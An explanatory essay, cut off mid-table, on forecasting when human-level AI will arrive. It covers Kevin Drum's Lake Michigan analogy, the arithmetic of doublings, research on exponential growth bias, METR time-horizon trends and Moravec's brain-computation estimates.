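# Projecting when machine intelligence will arrive from the history of AI, and why exponential progress looks distant until it is close

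## What an arrival-time projection is, and the one that pointed to 2025

An arrival-time projection is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability, usually that of a human. The forecaster picks something that has grown over the history of AI, measures how fast it grows, decides how much of it would amount to human-level ability, and calculates the arrival date, when it will reach that amount. Computer scientists, philosophers and journalists have been making such projections for decades.

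One of the best-known projections came from Kevin Drum, a journalist at the American magazine Mother Jones, in a May 2013 article titled "Welcome, Robot Overlords. Please Don't Fire Us?" Drum based the timing on a story about a lake, but much of the article concerned jobs and wages. Brookings' *For the Last Time, Robots Do NOT Cause Unemployment*, a hostile op-ed, called the article influential and attacked its economics but did not challenge its timing.

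*Kevin Drum's Article about AI and Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage in which Drum asks the reader to imagine that it is 1940 and Lake Michigan is empty. You may pour in one fluid ounce of water, and every eighteen months you may add twice as much as the time before. By 1950 you have added about a gallon, and by 1960 a little over 150 gallons. By 1970 you have added 16,000 gallons, enough for a suburban swimming pool. In 2010, after seventy years, the lake bed has puddles a few inches deep. By 2020 the water is about 40 feet deep, and by 2025 the lake is full.

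Drum explained his choice of each number in a passage that a mailing-list poster, Jed, copied out. The year 1940 is roughly when the first programmable computer appeared. Eighteen months is the doubling time in Moore's law, the rule of thumb about how fast computers improve. The lake's volume in fluid ounces is roughly the number of calculations a human brain performs each second. *Your Brain = Lake Michigan* (Wood, 2013), written after an interview with Drum for the radio programme Marketplace Tech, puts that number at about 10 petaflops, or 10 quadrillion (10^16) arithmetic operations per second.

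In Mother Jones' *Who Will Own Our Future Robot Overlords?*, a companion blog post, Drum credited the idea to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who liked to tell the legend of the chessboard. The inventor of chess asks a king for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third, and so on, and the king agrees because the request sounds small. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Anyone Immune* (2011) describes how the book *Race Against the Machine* applied the legend to computing, starting in 1958 with a doubling every 18 months. Thirty-two doublings, half the board, take 48 years, ending in 2006.

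### What the 2025 date meant

Drum's 2025 date was for hardware. If Moore's law held, computers would by then perform about 10^16 calculations a second, as many as a brain. The British political website ConservativeHome read the article correctly when it came out, telling readers that the robot rebellion was not twelve years away and quoting Drum's concession that "raw speed isn't everything". The article's date for machines as smart as people was 2040, the year of its opening scene, in which computers the size of a softball match human intelligence and nobody needs to work. The Daily Beast's *The Robots Are Coming!* (2013) took 2040 as the arrival date, as did *When Will AI Be Created?*, a reply to Drum and others from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

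Other journalists conflated the two dates. Marketplace's *Why we could all be replaced by robots in the near future* (2013) attributed to Drum a prediction that robots would take all of our jobs by 2025. The notes for that day's episode (Marketplace, 2013) changed this to almost all. Yet Wood's item, published on the same site that day, gave 2025 as the date for computing power and 2040 for the robot future. Kotaku Australia, a games site, followed an animation of the filling lake directly with a reference to Skynet, the self-aware machine of the Terminator films. The subtitle of Drum's article probably added to the confusion. Siegel's repost, *Welcome, Robot Overlords. Please don’t fire us?* (2013), gives it as saying that machines would "definitely take our jobs, and sooner than you think".

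The confusion has outlived the date. Kotak, in *Prashant Kotak's Shortform*, a note on LessWrong written after 2025 had passed, reports that the lake "has filled up" and expects machine intelligence to outstrip humanity by an order of magnitude within six years. Four more doublings do fit into six years. They are doublings of computing power, though, and the lake story contains nothing that turns computing power into intelligence. Drum had left fifteen years for that, and in later articles left longer. (Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, also gave 2025 as an estimate, but that was a separate forecast and it concerned human-level AI itself.)

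### The four parts of a projection

Drum's water analogy illustrates an argument with four parts: a measured quantity, a growth rate, a target, and an assumption that reaching the target brings the ability. Any arrival-time projection needs all four, and each can be wrong in a different way.

The projection is about computing power, which can be measured in several ways. Wood understood Drum to mean the capacity of an average computer in 2025. But in a 2017 sequel for Mother Jones, Drum observed that the fastest computer in the world already had about the power of a brain, at a cost of more than $100 million. A government laboratory could therefore have that much computing power in 2017, while everybody else was still years away from it. MIRI also distinguishes the speed of a single processor, which stopped following Moore's law in 2004, from the amount of computation a dollar buys, which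 kept growing on trend. A projection made in 2003 from single-processor speed would have failed within a year.

The water in the lake story grows exponentially, meaning that it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The rate of such growth is usually given as the time the quantity takes to double. With a doubling time of 18 months, the water multiplies about a hundredfold every decade, which is why Drum's figures run from one gallon to 150 to 16,000.

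On a linear scale, equal distances stand for equal amounts, so a chart tall enough to show the whole lake shows one gallon and 16,000 gallons as the same flat line at the bottom. Equal distances on a logarithmic scale stand for equal factors, so exponential growth climbs by the same height each decade and becomes a straight line. Forecasters like logarithmic charts because a straight line is easy to extend with a ruler.

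Drum took the doubling rate from Moore's law, which began in 1965, when Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, plotted how many components fitted on a chip. The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes that the graph had only four real data points, for 1962 to 1965. Later writers turned the count of components into a count of transistors, and then into a rule about computing power in general. They also disagree about the pace. Penn Engineering's *In Question* gives a doubling every two years, while the economist John Quiggin (2012), in *Singularity review repost*, gives a range of eighteen months to two years. If the same number of doublings starts in 1940 but each takes 24 months instead of 18, the lake fills in about 2053 instead of 2025.

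It is safer to start from the present. The number of doublings between today's level and the target is the number of remaining doublings, and the arrival date follows from it:

years to arrival = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present level)

Drum's article also gave a present level. In the passage The Daily Beast quoted, computers had climbed from a trillionth of a brain's power to a billionth, then a millionth, "and now a thousandth". A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings. Starting from 2013, ten doublings end in 2028 if each takes 18 months, which is close enough to 2025 given that a thousandth is a round figure, and in 2033 if each takes two years. The disagreement over the doubling time in Moore's law therefore changes the projected date by five years, compared with twenty-eight when counting from 1940.

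The target is the level of the measured quantity that stands for human ability, in this case 10 petaflops. Nobody knows this number well, and in the 2017 sequel Drum widened it to between 10 and 50. Because growth is exponential, a fivefold error in the target shifts the projected date by only a little over two doublings, or about three and a half years at Drum's rate, and a tenfold error shifts it by five years.

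The last part of the projection is the assumption that reaching the target brings the ability. If that assumption is wrong, no such arithmetic limits the error. A computer as fast as a brain also needs suitable software. Drum knew this, and in Mother Jones' *Human Power Computers Are Not Too Far Over the Horizon* (2018) called software "almost certainly the gating item". In its reply to the 2013 article, MIRI argued that a measure is worth extrapolating if its progress is predictable enough to extend and some level of it robustly implies that human-level AI has arrived. MIRI knew of no measure in 2013 that anyone had shown to meet both conditions.

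Chess shows how a measure can pass one half of the test and fail the other. By 1989, programs had improved steadily for two decades, and people who extended the trend, including Kurzweil, got almost exactly the right year, 1997, for a computer to beat the world champion. The mathematician I. J. Good had written in 1976 that a program of grandmaster strength would bring machines "within an ace" of ultra-intelligence. Programs reached that strength, but ultra-intelligence did not follow, because the trend had measured only progress at chess.

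### What counts as human-level AI

"Human-level AI" broadly means AI that can do the mental work people do. Forecasters define it differently, so a date means little without the definition. MIRI gathered several surveys with differently worded questions that can seem interchangeable.

| What the survey asked about | Year | Central answer |
|---|---|---|
| Computers showing intelligence at adult human level | 1973 | More than 50 years away (most common answer) |
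| The knowledge and computing power to build a machine functionally equivalent to the brain | 2005 | 2085 (median) |
| Computers able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 2006 | More than 50 years, 41%; never, 41% |
| Human-level AI | 2011 | 2050 (median date for a 50% chance) |
| AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2012 | 2035 (median date for a 50% chance) |

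Some of the spread comes from who answered. MIRI warns that most of these samples leaned towards AI enthusiasts, and the 2006 one included many college students. The wording of the questions probably contributed too. MIRI suspects that people answered "never" in 2006 partly because "every aspect" of intelligence made them think of consciousness, and that far fewer would have said so if asked about AI replacing humans in almost all jobs. An AI could meet the much lower standard in the 2012 question and still be very bad at running a kitchen or consoling a friend.

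Definitions also differ in whether they describe what a machine does or how it does it. In a 2016 study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, Luke Muehlhauser argued for forecasting what machines can do. That is what matters for risks and benefits, and it is probably easier to predict, because economic incentives favor a capability more strongly than any one technical route to it. For example, a forecast of the price of computation can remain correct even if the way people make chips changes completely.

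The answers in the table are also summaries, because a careful forecast spreads probability over many years. Surveys often measure that spread by asking for the dates by which the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened, as Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes. The 50% date is the median of the forecast, and a survey's headline figure is usually the median of all the respondents' medians. The mode is the single most likely date.

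The median and the mode of a forecast can be decades apart. In the 2011 survey the middle answers were 2028 for a 10% chance of arrival, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%. If these were one person's forecast, 40% of the probability would fall in the 22 years before 2050 and another 40% in the century after it. The most likely single year, the mode, would therefore come before 2050, even though the chance of arrival by 2050 is only 50%. Forecasts of AI tend to have this shape because arrival can be very late but cannot be earlier than now. Someone who quotes the mode will therefore seem to expect AI sooner than someone who quotes the median, though the two may hold the same view.

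### Three things to project

Drum projected hardware, as most early forecasters did. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the expected growth of computers, and treated software as an additional problem. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar comparison the same year in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* He converted brain volume into computing power using the retina, nerve tissue whose function robot-vision programs could imitate. Hardware appealed to forecasters because they had data on it. MIRI could find no trend in software, with the possible exception of chess, that had held up over several decades the way Moore's law had.

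Others have worked from the field's own record. One method is to estimate what share of human abilities machines have matched and how fast they are catching up, but nobody knows how to divide up human abilities or how much each should count. Drum made this kind of judgement in claiming that feeble early systems were signs that machine intelligence was close. Another method is to examine earlier forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala, in *How We’re Predicting AI*, collected 95 predicted dates and found that the experts contradicted one another, and Muehlhauser asked in a second 2016 study whether past over-hype should make people discount present estimates.

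The remaining option is to measure what AI systems can do and extend that trend. Chess strength was an early example. A more recent one is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A measure like this is much closer to the ability people care about than a count of calculations is, so the projection depends less on its final assumption. However, the data cover a far shorter period than the data for Moore's law did in 2013.

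## Why steady doubling looks like no progress until the end

Drum's lake looks empty for seventy years and then fills in about fifteen, although the rule for adding water never changes. An old puzzle shows the same effect over a month. Water lilies double the area they cover every day, and on day 30 they cover a whole pond. They cover half of it on day 29, one doubling earlier, although day 15 is the tempting answer. On day 25 they cover about 3% of the pond. On day 20, ten days before they cover all of it, they cover about 0.1%, and a visitor would see only a few leaves in a corner.

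The formula for the arrival date covers the lake, the pond and every other case of steady doubling. Its logarithm counts the remaining doublings. If the target is eight times the present level, log₂ 8 is 3, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and the target is three doubling times away. A second formula counts back from the target:

share of target reached = 2^(−remaining doublings)

Steadily doubling progress has covered half the distance to its goal when one doubling remains, a quarter when two remain, and about a thousandth when ten remain. These fractions don't depend on how long the growth has already lasted, so seventy years of negligible results are not, on their own, a reason to expect another seventy.

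### The lake, worked through

Lake Michigan holds about 1.7 × 10^17 US fluid ounces. Each of Drum's pours is one ounce more than all the earlier pours combined (1 + 2 + 4 makes 7, and the next pour is 8), so the water in the lake is always about twice the latest pour and also doubles every 18 months. After 56 doublings, in 2024, the lake is about 85% full, and the next pour, in the middle of 2025, more than fills it. If the water rose smoothly instead of arriving in batches, the lake would fill in 2024, after 56.2 doublings, or a little over 84 years from the start.

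The table uses the smooth version. The lake's average depth is 279 feet, and the last column is calculated as if the water were spread evenly over a flat bed.

| Year | Share of the time gone | Remaining doublings | Share of the lake filled | Depth of water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 71% | 16.2 | 0.0013% | 1 millimetre |
| 2010 | 83% | 9.6 | 0.13% | 4 inches |
| 2015 | 89% | 6.2 | 1.3% | 4 feet |
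| 2020 | 95% | 2.9 | 13% | 37 feet |
| 2023 | 98% | 0.9 | 53% | 149 feet |

The figures agree well with the story reproduced in *Kevin Drum’s Article about AI and Technology*, in which the lake floor has perhaps "a slight sheen" in 2000. At this pace, the water doubles three and a third times every five years, which multiplies it by about ten and moves the filled share of the lake one decimal place.

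By 2010, 83% of the time has gone and the lake is 0.13% full. Fourteen years remain, but an observer who projected the average pace of the first seventy years would expect the rest to take more than 50,000. An observer who started worrying once the lake was 1% full would have about ten years' notice, because 1% is always 6.6 doublings from the end.

### Where the surge comes from

Drum writes that "things suddenly change" just before the end. This is true for anybody who wants to sail on the lake, because the last eighteen months bring as much water as all the years before them. But the curve has no point at which slow growth turns into fast growth.

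Suppose the same rule were used to fill a 16,000-gallon swimming pool. By 1950 the pool holds about a gallon, by 1960 a little over 150 gallons, or 1% of its capacity, and by 1970 it is full. The owner would remember the 1940s and 1950s as wasted effort and the 1960s as a breakthrough, while a person filling the lake at the same rate would have noticed no progress in any of those decades.

This happens because any stretch of an exponential curve is a scaled copy of every other stretch of the same length. A graph of the water from 1940 to 1970, with the full pool at the top edge, is identical to a graph of the lake's last thirty years, with the full lake at the top edge. The apparent bend, which some writers call the knee of the curve, is near the right-hand side of both graphs, and its position depends on the amount of water chosen for the top edge.

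So the surge needs two ingredients besides the growth itself: a fixed target and a linear scale. On a logarithmic scale the lake's growth is a straight line, and no year stands out. It would be wrong to conclude that the logarithmic chart is the honest one and the surge an illusion. A boat needs a certain number of feet of water, and a chart on which 4 inches and 37 feet are two equal steps apart from the full lake's neighbourhood hides that. The better scale depends on whether the thing people care about follows the amount or the number of doublings. (Abilities can also appear suddenly for reasons that have nothing to do with the scale of a chart.)

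### What moves the date

In the legend of the chessboard, the king owes about 4 billion grains of rice for the first half of the board, on the order of a hundred tonnes, which a kingdom can supply. For the whole board he owes 1.8 × 10^19 grains, which exceeded the kingdom's entire store in the version told by the economists Levy and Tasoff (2016) in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*. With a hundred times as much rice, the king would have lasted fewer than seven squares longer.

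A tenfold error in the target, here the size of the lake, also shifts the projected date by 3.3 doublings, or five years, whether the forecaster makes the projection in 1940 or in 2020. A tenfold error in the present level shifts the date by the same amount, because the number of doublings left depends only on the ratio of the target to the present level.

An error in the doubling time behaves differently, because it recurs with every doubling still to come:

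shift in arrival date = remaining doublings × error in doubling time

This is why lengthening the doubling time from 18 months to 24 delays the date the lake fills by decades when the count starts in 1940, but by only a year and a half when three doublings remain.

| Remaining doublings | Delay if each takes 24 months, not 18 | Delay if the target is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 28 years | 5 years |
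| 20 | 10 years | 5 years |
| 10 | 5 years | 5 years |
| 3 | 1.5 years | 5 years |

The two errors matter equally when about ten doublings remain. A forecaster with more doublings left should focus on measuring the growth rate, and one with fewer should focus on deciding what the target is. Drum estimated in 2013 that about ten doublings remained, so he had reason to worry about both errors. The formulas assume a constant doubling time, so they no longer give the date if growth speeds up or levels off.

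### How people misjudge exponential growth

Drum argued that so few people saw the lake filling because human brains think in straight lines. Psychologists and economists have tested that idea for half a century and call the error exponential growth bias. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) defines it as a tendency to "linearize" exponential functions when judging them by intuition.

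In 1975, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria ran what seems to be the first published experiment on how people extrapolate exponential growth. They showed people the first values of a fast-growing series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to continue it by intuition. Often two-thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. A later paper, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, describes the model that fitted the answers, in which people apply a constant growth factor that is much too small. Where the true factor per step is e^b, they behave as though it were e^(βb), with β typically below 0.2.

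If a quantity doubles at every step, a person with a β of 0.2 expects it to grow by about 15% per step instead of 100%. After ten steps, the person expects it to have grown fourfold, but it has grown 1,024-fold. In 2010, the same person watching the lake would feel that the water was doubling every seven and a half years and would expect the lake to be full in about 2082. The title of the later paper indicates that showing people more of the series did not improve their extrapolations, so a long history of AI may not, by itself, give people a feel for its pace.

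*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that people misjudged exponential growth considerably less when they saw a falling series, such as land per person, instead of a rising one, such as people per unit of land. Even then, only about a quarter of those who worked with numbers gave statistically correct answers.

Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 experiment "seriously flawed" and treats its decades of citations as a warning to check famous evidence. But Hamann concedes in the title that the study may have been right anyway, and later researchers have found the same bias with quite different tasks.

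Stango and Zinman looked for exponential growth bias in American household surveys from 1977 and 1983. The surveys asked people how much they would repay in total on a loan paid off in monthly instalments over a year, and what interest rate that implied. According to Levy and Tasoff, 98% of people gave too low a rate. For example, someone who borrows $1,000 and pays back $100 a month for a year pays $200 in interest, which looks like 20%. Because the debt shrinks every month, the annual rate is about 35%. Households that made larger errors borrowed more and saved less.

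This is a rather indirect measure of how people see exponential growth. Levy and Tasoff object that it rests on a single question, which takes several steps of arithmetic, offers no reward for a correct answer and lets people fall back on what they believe is a normal interest rate. In their own experiment, they asked 569 people from a panel of American households ten questions and paid them for accuracy. In one question, people had to say what fixed sum would equal the value, after 20 periods, of a $100 asset that grows by 10% each period.

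The correct answer is $673. Somebody who ignores compounding adds $10 twenty times and answers $300. Levy and Tasoff scored each participant on a scale from 0, for people who ignore compounding entirely, to 1, for people who compound correctly. About a third of participants scored 0, and 96% scored below 1. The median was 0.6, which corresponds to an answer of about $400.

Participants had a week to answer and could use calculators, spreadsheets or advice from friends. Age and education made no difference to the score. In a second round, 185 of the participants could use a graph to see how $100 would grow over any period they chose, but this made no difference either. About three-quarters of the sample got a single period of growth exactly right, so they had trouble with compounding rather than with percentages.

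Cordes, Foltice and Langer suggest in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* that tools help so little because a calculator prevents only arithmetic mistakes, and its user still has to know what to calculate. Participants in the study also strongly overestimated the accuracy of their answers, so people who would benefit from checking an estimate may see no need to.

### The pandemic studies, and whether a doubling time helps

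People can misjudge exponential growth even when they are recalling the past few days rather than imagining a distant future. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020) asked Americans to recall the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. The participants remembered something close to a straight line. Their figures were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

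In a second study, a three-sentence warning that mentioned cases were doubling every three days partly corrected the error. In the third, all participants learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time before estimating the number fifteen days ahead. Half gave a single figure. The others worked up to it in five three-day steps, and their final estimates were 173% higher, so knowing the doubling time was evidently not enough to make people use it.

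A Swiss experiment from the same month compared ways of asking about exponential growth. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, asked 459 university students to predict, without calculators, how infections would spread in a country that had 974 of them. Some students were told that infections grew by 26% a day, and others that they doubled every three days, which is the same rate. Some had to say how many people would be infected in 30 days, and others how long it would take to reach a million infections. A second version of the problem used slower growth. In the table, the figure in brackets is the share of students who underestimated the growth, by giving too few cases or too late a date.

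| Question | Correct answer | Median, told the daily growth rate | Median, told the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth: cases after 30 days | about 1 million | 15,000 (90%) | 256,000 (67%) |
| Fast growth: days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 (42%) | 30 (21%) |
| Slow growth: cases after 30 days | about 13,000 | 5,000 (65%) | 15,000 (41%) |
| Slow growth: days until 1 million cases | 80 | 90 (54%) | 80 (28%) |

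Describing growth by its doubling time reduced the bias in every version of the problem. Asking for a date instead of an amount also reduced it, and the effect was larger for fast growth.

This finding bears directly on arrival-time projections, which also estimate how long a quantity will take to reach a target. Students who had the present level, the target and the doubling time mostly got the date right or nearly right. The numbers suited mental arithmetic, since going from 974 to a million takes almost exactly ten doublings, and Kucharski, in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, recommends remembering that ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand. Still, the result suggests that people go wrong mainly when they try to picture a future amount from a present one, as the observer at the lake does in 2010.

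People can also underestimate exponential growth when they see it on a chart. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. The participants extended straight lines accurately but consistently underestimated exponential growth when the points were noisy, whether they answered with a number or by pointing. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports an experiment with 122 participants during the pandemic, in which the underestimates were worst on linear scales.

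Logarithmic scales can also mislead people about growth. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, participants underestimated future growth on a linear scale and overestimated it on a logarithmic one, where many misread the small marks between the labelled values. Forecasters who regularly use logarithmic charts could therefore overestimate growth while the public underestimates it.

### The bias as an argument about AI

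Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who previously worked on DeepMind's game-playing programs, brought this argument to a wide audience in his 2025 essay "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again". The "again" refers to the early weeks of COVID-19, when commentators kept treating a global outbreak as a remote possibility even after the trend clearly pointed to one. Schrittwieser compared this to talk of an AI bubble. He argued that people see an AI system make mistakes and conclude that it will never do the task well, although a few years earlier AI systems could not attempt the task at all.

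The essay relied on time-horizon measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Are We Misreading the AI Exponential?*, an October 2025 podcast interview with Schrittwieser, discusses task lengths that double every three to four months. That trend pointed to AI agents working a full day on their own by 2026 and performing at expert level across a broad range of work by 2027.

By February 2026 the comparison had become common in the technology industry. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) quotes a British entrepreneur and AI researcher describing the situation as "Nothing, nothing, nothing, everything". The description fits both the lake table and the United States in March 2020, when, by Lammers and colleagues' figures, infections rose from a few dozen to 200,000, or roughly a dozen doublings in one month.

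The comparison works well against the argument that AI must be far from its target because decades of effort have brought it so little of the way. Under steady doubling, progress ten doublings from the end should be only a small share of the target. But an observer would see the same small share if growth were about to stop or had never been exponential, and the experiments cannot distinguish these cases. Some participants knew the growth rate or doubling time, and others had only data or their own memory to go on, but the researchers always knew the right answer because they had chosen the curve or could calculate the answer or look it up. The experiments show that people underestimate exponential growth, but the psychology of people who doubt that AI progress is exponential cannot settle whether it is.

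Lagerkvist (2023), in *Exponential Functions and Scientific Progress*, more directly attacks the argument that general AI is just around the corner because scientific progress is exponential and a chatbot is already near human level on certain tasks. Lagerkvist accepts that science advances unevenly, with surges between quieter years, but denies that this makes its progress exponential. Many curves get steeper without doubling at a fixed interval. For example, if the water in the lake had grown with the cube of the time elapsed, the lake would also have filled faster and faster, but it would have been 57% full in 2010, and nobody would have thought the task futile.

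We can expect an epidemic to grow exponentially at first because each infected person infects others at a roughly steady rate. The exponential growth ends when the virus runs short of people to infect. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, note that most or all of the processes people use as examples of exponential growth have such a ceiling. The mechanism behind AI's trend is not as well understood, so the case for an exponential has to come from the data.

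METR's David Rein says in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) that the length of tasks models can complete has followed an exponential very closely for roughly five years. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises much of the work behind METR's graph but objects to extrapolations from it, such as the claim that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most messy mental tasks of over an hour. Coast FM reported that by February 2026 the trend had continued and even sped up. This does not show that the claim Marcus criticized was right, because that claim was about mental work in general and METR's tasks are largely software.

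The newest data points are also imprecise. METR's Joel Becker told Sky News that the staff were "increasingly nervous" about their measurements. METR was finding it harder and harder to devise tasks that properly tested the best models. Becker nevertheless thought progress was accelerating, and had stopped paying into a pension.

Whether progress looks exponential also depends on the unit. The same series of models can form a nearly straight line on an index that combines many benchmark scores and an exponential curve on a chart of task length. If each step on the index corresponds to a doubling of task length, the two charts contain the same information. Someone who says that AI is improving exponentially is therefore also making a claim about which unit matters, and anyone who accuses others of exponential growth bias overlooks that claim.

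If task length is the right unit and keeps doubling, disagreements about the target length matter much less. Coast FM gives METR's long-run doubling time as roughly seven months. At that pace, a target ten times longer delays arrival by less than two years, and one a thousand times longer by less than six. A sceptic who expects a much later date has to argue that the doubling will slow or stop, or that completing longer tasks of the kind METR measures does not amount to human-level AI.

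## Projecting from hardware: when computers match the brain

A hardware projection estimates the year when a machine of a chosen price will do as many calculations per second as a brain. Hans Moravec set out the method in detail in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, and later forecasters have mostly used or disputed it.

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec used the retina to estimate how much computing power matches a given amount of nerve tissue. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, roughly ten times a second, and a vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection.

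100 instructions × 1 million points × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions a second

The retina's processing is equivalent to 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so at the same computing power per unit of volume, it matches 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

Moravec tested this figure against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine each one. At chess, Deep Blue was therefore equivalent to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and counted this as support for his figure. The support is weak because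 nobody had measured that share, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg questioned Moravec's method of scaling up from the retina to the whole brain. The retina is flat and highly optimized, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. The brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neuron count instead of volume would cut Moravec's estimate to between 1 and 10 million MIPS. (Sandberg wrote that Moravec's figure might be too small, but a smaller ratio would make it too large.) Sandberg's own rough count of signals between groups of neurons in the cortex gave 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that volume was the better guide, because two small neurons use as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice the size. He conceded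 that the retina might be more or less efficient than average brain tissue.

The last input was price. Moravec argued that nobody would tie up a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do, so he set the threshold at about $1,000. According to Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, a personal computer of 1997 ran at a little over 100 MIPS, about a millionth of the brain's computing power, so matching the brain would take 20 doublings. Computing power for a given price had doubled every two years until about 1980, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. Moravec projected a match in the 2020s; 20 doublings from 1997 would end in 2017 at the one-year rate, 2027 at the 18-month rate and 2037 at the two-year rate.

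### Does AI keep pace with its hardware?

This date is only for when computer hardware will match the brain. To project when AI will arrive, Moravec added the claim that AI programs improve about as fast as researchers get access to faster machines.

Some of his evidence came from robot vision. With 1 MIPS a program could follow a white line, with 10 MIPS it could track a complicated grey patch, and with 100 MIPS it could follow a road. Programs for reading printed text improved similarly. At 10 MIPS they relied on letter shapes that programmers had described by hand, and at 100 MIPS they could learn an unfamiliar typeface from examples.

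Moravec also used the claim to explain why AI had disappointed people for so long. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became 100,000 times more powerful, but the ones that ran AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS, because budgets shrank as fast as prices fell. Researchers used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. When prices could fall no further, the power available to each program began to double every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and in those years machines started to recognize speech and drive across the country. Chess programmers never had this shortage, because manufacturers lent them their best machines for the publicity, and chess programs improved throughout.

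The economist Robin Hanson asked whose computer matters for AI progress. If AI advances with the power of the typical researcher's machine, the field could speed itself up by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec replied with a simple model in which a thousand researchers, each with a computer that costs as much as their salary, reach human-level AI in year 20, when each computer reaches 100 million MIPS. Firing half of them and doubling the computing power of the others saves one year. Keeping only ten, with a $10 million machine each, saves six years, but Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error in that time. He therefore defended the link between AI progress and the typical researcher's machine only for conditions at the time, when there were many researchers and little hardware.

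Hanson also noticed that Moravec's examples all came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed to need so much computing. Those researchers had chosen problems they believed were limited by a lack of knowledge, and Moravec had no evidence that faster machines would help with those problems.

Later events have mostly favored Moravec. In his review *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander attributes the improvement in AI since 2020 to computing power, specifically the construction of giant data centers. Hanson's distinction has also become less sharp, because language models get their knowledge by training on enormous amounts of text, and that training uses much of the computing power.

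### How much computing power a brain has

Other estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain vary widely. In 2005, Ray Kurzweil estimated 10^16 calculations a second. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in a 2008 study of how to copy a brain in software, gave a range of estimates, depending on how much biological detail the copy had to include. Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) and concluded that 10^15 operations a second is more likely than not to be enough.

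Grace (2015) converted several of these figures into prices. At the time, 10^13 operations a second cost about a dollar an hour, and the price was falling tenfold roughly every four years. The last column of the table gives the year when the price of renting a brain's worth of computing falls to $100 an hour, about the cost of an expensive worker. The row for Carlsmith's later estimate uses the same prices.

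| Estimate | Operations per second | Cost per hour in 2015 | Year it costs $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10^13 (converted from MIPS) | $3 | 2009 |
| Carlsmith | 10^15 | $100 | 2015 |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | $1,000 | 2019 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, firing of neurons | 10^18 | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical activity inside cells | 10^22 | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemistry of cells | 10^25 | $1 trillion | 2055 |

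The highest estimate is about 300 billion times the lowest, and the dates span 46 years. Much of this spread comes from people answering different questions. Moravec asked how much computing an efficient program would need to do the brain's work. Sandberg and Bostrom asked how much it would take to reproduce the way the brain does that work, and their most detailed version, which tracks individual molecules, needs 10^43 operations a second. A forecaster who expects engineers to write or train programs rather than copy the brain has little reason to use the bottom rows of the table.

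Estimates differ even among people asking Moravec's question. Carlsmith found anything from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, a range that moves the date by 16 years at Grace's rate of price decline. He put the probability that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at less than 10%. He compared the exercise to planning a brick bridge by studying an old steel one, which may show that 100,000 bricks would certainly be enough but not the smallest number that would do.

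Neuroscience is unlikely to narrow the range soon. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. But as of Carlsmith's report, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations.

### Any machine, an affordable machine, and the software

A hardware projection can refer to the date when the first machine has a brain's computing power, when an affordable machine has it, or when software puts it to use. Moravec's forecasts switched among these three dates over 34 years. The table draws on his 1988 book *Mind Children*, *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), and his later publications.

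| Forecast from | Brain's operations per second | Machine that would match it | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked microprocessors, costing a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
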